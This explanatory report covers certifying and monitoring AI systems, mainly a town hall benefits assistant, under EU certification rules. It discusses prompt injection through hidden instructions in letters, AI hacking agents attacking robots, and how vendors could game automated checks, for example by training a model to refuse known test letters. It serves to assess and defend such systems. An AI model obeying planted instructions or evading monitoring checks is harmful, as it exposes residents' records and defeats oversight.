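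Re-evaluation could delay urgent patches, so a laboratory can assess a vendor's patching procedure in advance. The vendor may then release a patch for a critical flaw immediately, but must send it to the laboratory within five working days.

The rule on flaws that cannot be fixed would make it hard for language models to keep a certificate, since no patch removes prompt injection. If a laboratory found that hidden instructions worked against the product in its intended environment, the certification body would have to withdraw the certificate.

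National authorities must check a sample of at least 4% of certificates each year. They choose the sample according to risk, but if they chose at random at that minimum rate, a certificate would have less than a one-in-five chance of being checked in five years. Most monitoring therefore depends on certificate holders, complaints and reports of new flaws.

A suspension lasts up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend it to a year in total. The holder has to tell buyers and stop advertising the product as certified. But the certificate stays legally valid during the suspension, so a buyer who checks only whether it is valid could be misled. ENISA's website has to show whether each certificate is in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired, and which product versions it covers.

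### When the model changes faster than the laboratory works

Suppose a full evaluation takes six months and the developer replaces the language model every three:

| Date | Model in use | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A | Starts evaluating A |
| 1 April | B | Still evaluating A |
| 1 July | C | Finishes A and starts evaluating C |
| 1 October | D | Still evaluating C |
| 1 January | E | Finishes C |

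Each certificate arrives three months after its model is retired, so the model handling applications never has a certificate. A second laboratory could evaluate B and D, but those certificates would also arrive three months late.

If each model stays in use for *V* months and its evaluation takes *E* months from release, a certificate covers the model in use for 1 − *E*/*V* of the time, or never if *E* is at least as long as *V*. If models change yearly and evaluation takes six months, a certificate would cover the model in use half the time. If they change every three months and evaluation takes one month, it would cover the model two-thirds of the time. Early access to new models would help because the laboratory could start evaluating them before release.

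The vendor could instead pay the developer to keep one model available. If the laboratory evaluates each model for six months and the town hall then uses it for a year, the laboratory can start evaluating the next model halfway through that year. After the first evaluation, the town hall would always have a certified model, but it would be between six and 18 months old. By the end of a model's year in use, the developer would have released five newer ones, some of which might resist attacks better. The vendor would also need a plan for a serious flaw in the old model, since the only quick repair might be to switch to an uncertified one.

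Certifying the update process is faster than recertifying each new model. The certification body approves a set of tests in advance, and the vendor keeps the old model running until the new one passes. If the tests take two weeks, each model enters service two weeks late, but none does so untested. However, two weeks of testing will find fewer problems than six months would, and the vendor may learn to build models that pass those tests. The certificate would also apply mainly to the update procedure, which could be sound and still let a bad model through.

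The EUCC's patching rules probably don't cover a new language model, because they apply to predetermined minor changes and critical repairs, and a new model would usually be a major change. For the benefits assistant, it makes sense to keep the same language model for a year and use the faster process for changes to the system prompt and the text-recognition model.

### The argument that hacking agents make certificates expire early

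Even a fixed product becomes less secure as attackers improve. In July 2026 Mayoral-Vilches argued that the Cyber Resilience Act rests on four unstated premises:

- Finding vulnerabilities takes scarce human skill.
- A maker can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale.
- Exploitation is rare enough to notice.
- Repairs keep pace with discoveries.

He thinks the law can still work without the first premise, because makers can decide which flaws to fix first and document their reasons. The failure of the other three premises is worse. If a new hacking agent can break into a certified camera, the camera becomes unsafe even though its maker has changed nothing. The law requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification of the product, so improved attacks do not trigger one.

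The paper makes a good case that attackers now need less time, but a weaker case that AI contributed to the change. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that most of the drop came before general-purpose hacking agents were in use. He repeated the analysis with ENISA's vulnerability database, but 1,628 of its 1,632 usable records were also in CISA's catalogue, so this was hardly an independent check.

He makes six predictions and states what would refute each:

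| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| AI succeeds more often on tests with real vulnerabilities before December 2027 | Success stays flat or falls through 2027 |
| Official guidance judges makers by how well they prioritise repairs | Guidance counts patches and sets no standard for prioritising |
| Critics challenge the 24- and 72-hour reporting deadlines | No documented challenge through 2028 |
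| "Actively exploited" becomes too vague to trigger reports, and officials reinterpret it | The term keeps a stable, workable meaning through 2028 |
| People publicly dispute one-time assessments after an AI agent compromises many unchanged, compliant products | Such assessments still count as adequate at the law's first review, despite mass exploitation by agents |
| An EU body proposes making attackers' abilities part of the assessment | All official rules through 2028 look only at the product at one point in time |

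The fifth prediction is the best test of the main argument. The third is too easy to fulfil, since the paper itself challenges the deadlines. The EUCC arguably fulfilled the sixth before it was made, because its rules already allow a reassessment when only the threats have changed. But the EUCC lacks an automatic trigger for reassessment, such as a new attack tool that defeats similar products.

Mayoral-Vilches proposes that a certificate should confirm that an AI defender continuously tests and protects the product. In his demonstration, an attacking AI agent tried to take over two robots, first without and then with a defence called Robot Immune System:

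| Robot | Attack objectives achieved without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 humanoid | 79% | 14% |
| Hookii lawn mower | 75% | 8% |

With the defence running, the attacker never gained privileged or safety-critical control. But the defence combines the AI agent with a firewall and other conventional protections, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The paper doesn't report how many runs these percentages are based on. The results suggest that the product, Robot Immune System, helps, but they don't test whether a continuously updated certificate would be reliable. His employer, Alias Robotics, sells the product and would profit from a law that required continuous defence. He warns that the defender can itself be attacked and that the requirement could be expensive for small makers.

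### Continuous checks on the benefits assistant

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes continuous assurance for AI agents, modelled on tools that constantly monitor an organisation's security settings. The framework breaks a rule into specific claims and links each claim to a safeguard and to evidence that the safeguard works. Software turns the evidence into a pass or a fail, then combines the results for the whole system and the organisation. A claim fails if the safeguard it depends on fails.

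The paper compares 13 existing frameworks and finds them too dependent on documents and occasional reviews. It rates its own framework "posture-ready" on a benchmark the same researchers designed, which is weak evidence of the framework's quality. It also maps Australia's AI guardrails onto Microsoft 365 Copilot. The mapping shows that someone can apply the method to a real product, but not that the method catches failures sooner than an audit would.

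For the benefits assistant, the method would work best for checking permissions. Every hour, software could submit an application for one invented resident and try to open another's record. In January, this check would have failed within an hour of the change to the database account, weeks before the attack.

Hidden instructions are harder to monitor because test results vary by chance. If the assistant's true success rate were 1%, running the 200-pair test every night would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and staff might start to ignore them. The vendor could combine the results of several nights, but would need new letters each night.

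A vendor could also game automated checks by training the model to refuse the test letters, or by blocking access to the invented resident's record while leaving real records open. The laboratory should keep some test letters secret and replace them regularly, and the town hall should create the test records itself.

Much of the evidence still comes from suppliers. The town hall can check its own database, but it has to rely on the developer to say which language model is running. A sudden shift in the answers to a fixed set of questions might reveal an unannounced change, though a small change could go unnoticed.

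Finally, somebody has to act on a failed check. The certification body may hesitate to withdraw a certificate from a vendor that pays it, and the town hall may hesitate to stop a service that residents need. The EUCC allows 30 days for proposing a remedy and a year's suspension, so a certificate could stay formally valid for about 13 months after the certification body reports a fault. The town hall's contract should state that a failed permission check switches off record lookups immediately. A named official can then decide whether to restore them, and the certification body can decide whether to withdraw the certificate.

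### How to recognise an out-of-date certificate

A reader can find most of the signs by comparing the certificate with the live system:

| What to compare | Sign that the certificate is out of date |
|---|---|
| Model versions and system prompt | A difference that no maintenance or retest report explains |
| Tools and permissions | A new tool, or an account with wider access |
| Assumptions about staff | Caseworkers no longer read every letter, or most of those tested have left |
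| Date of the last attack test | Researchers have since published an attack that works on similar products |
| Official status | Suspended, withdrawn or expired |
| The vendor's account of its monitoring | "Continuous monitoring" without dates, failures or the name of whoever checks the results |

After the February attack, the town hall checks the benefits assistant against its certificate. The database account and the lookup tool no longer match it, and five of the 12 caseworkers who took part in the test have left. The certification body withdraws the certificate, then issues a new one once the laboratory has repeated the affected tests. The new certificate is valid for a year, but lapses earlier if anyone widens the listed permissions before the laboratory has retried the 80 forbidden actions.
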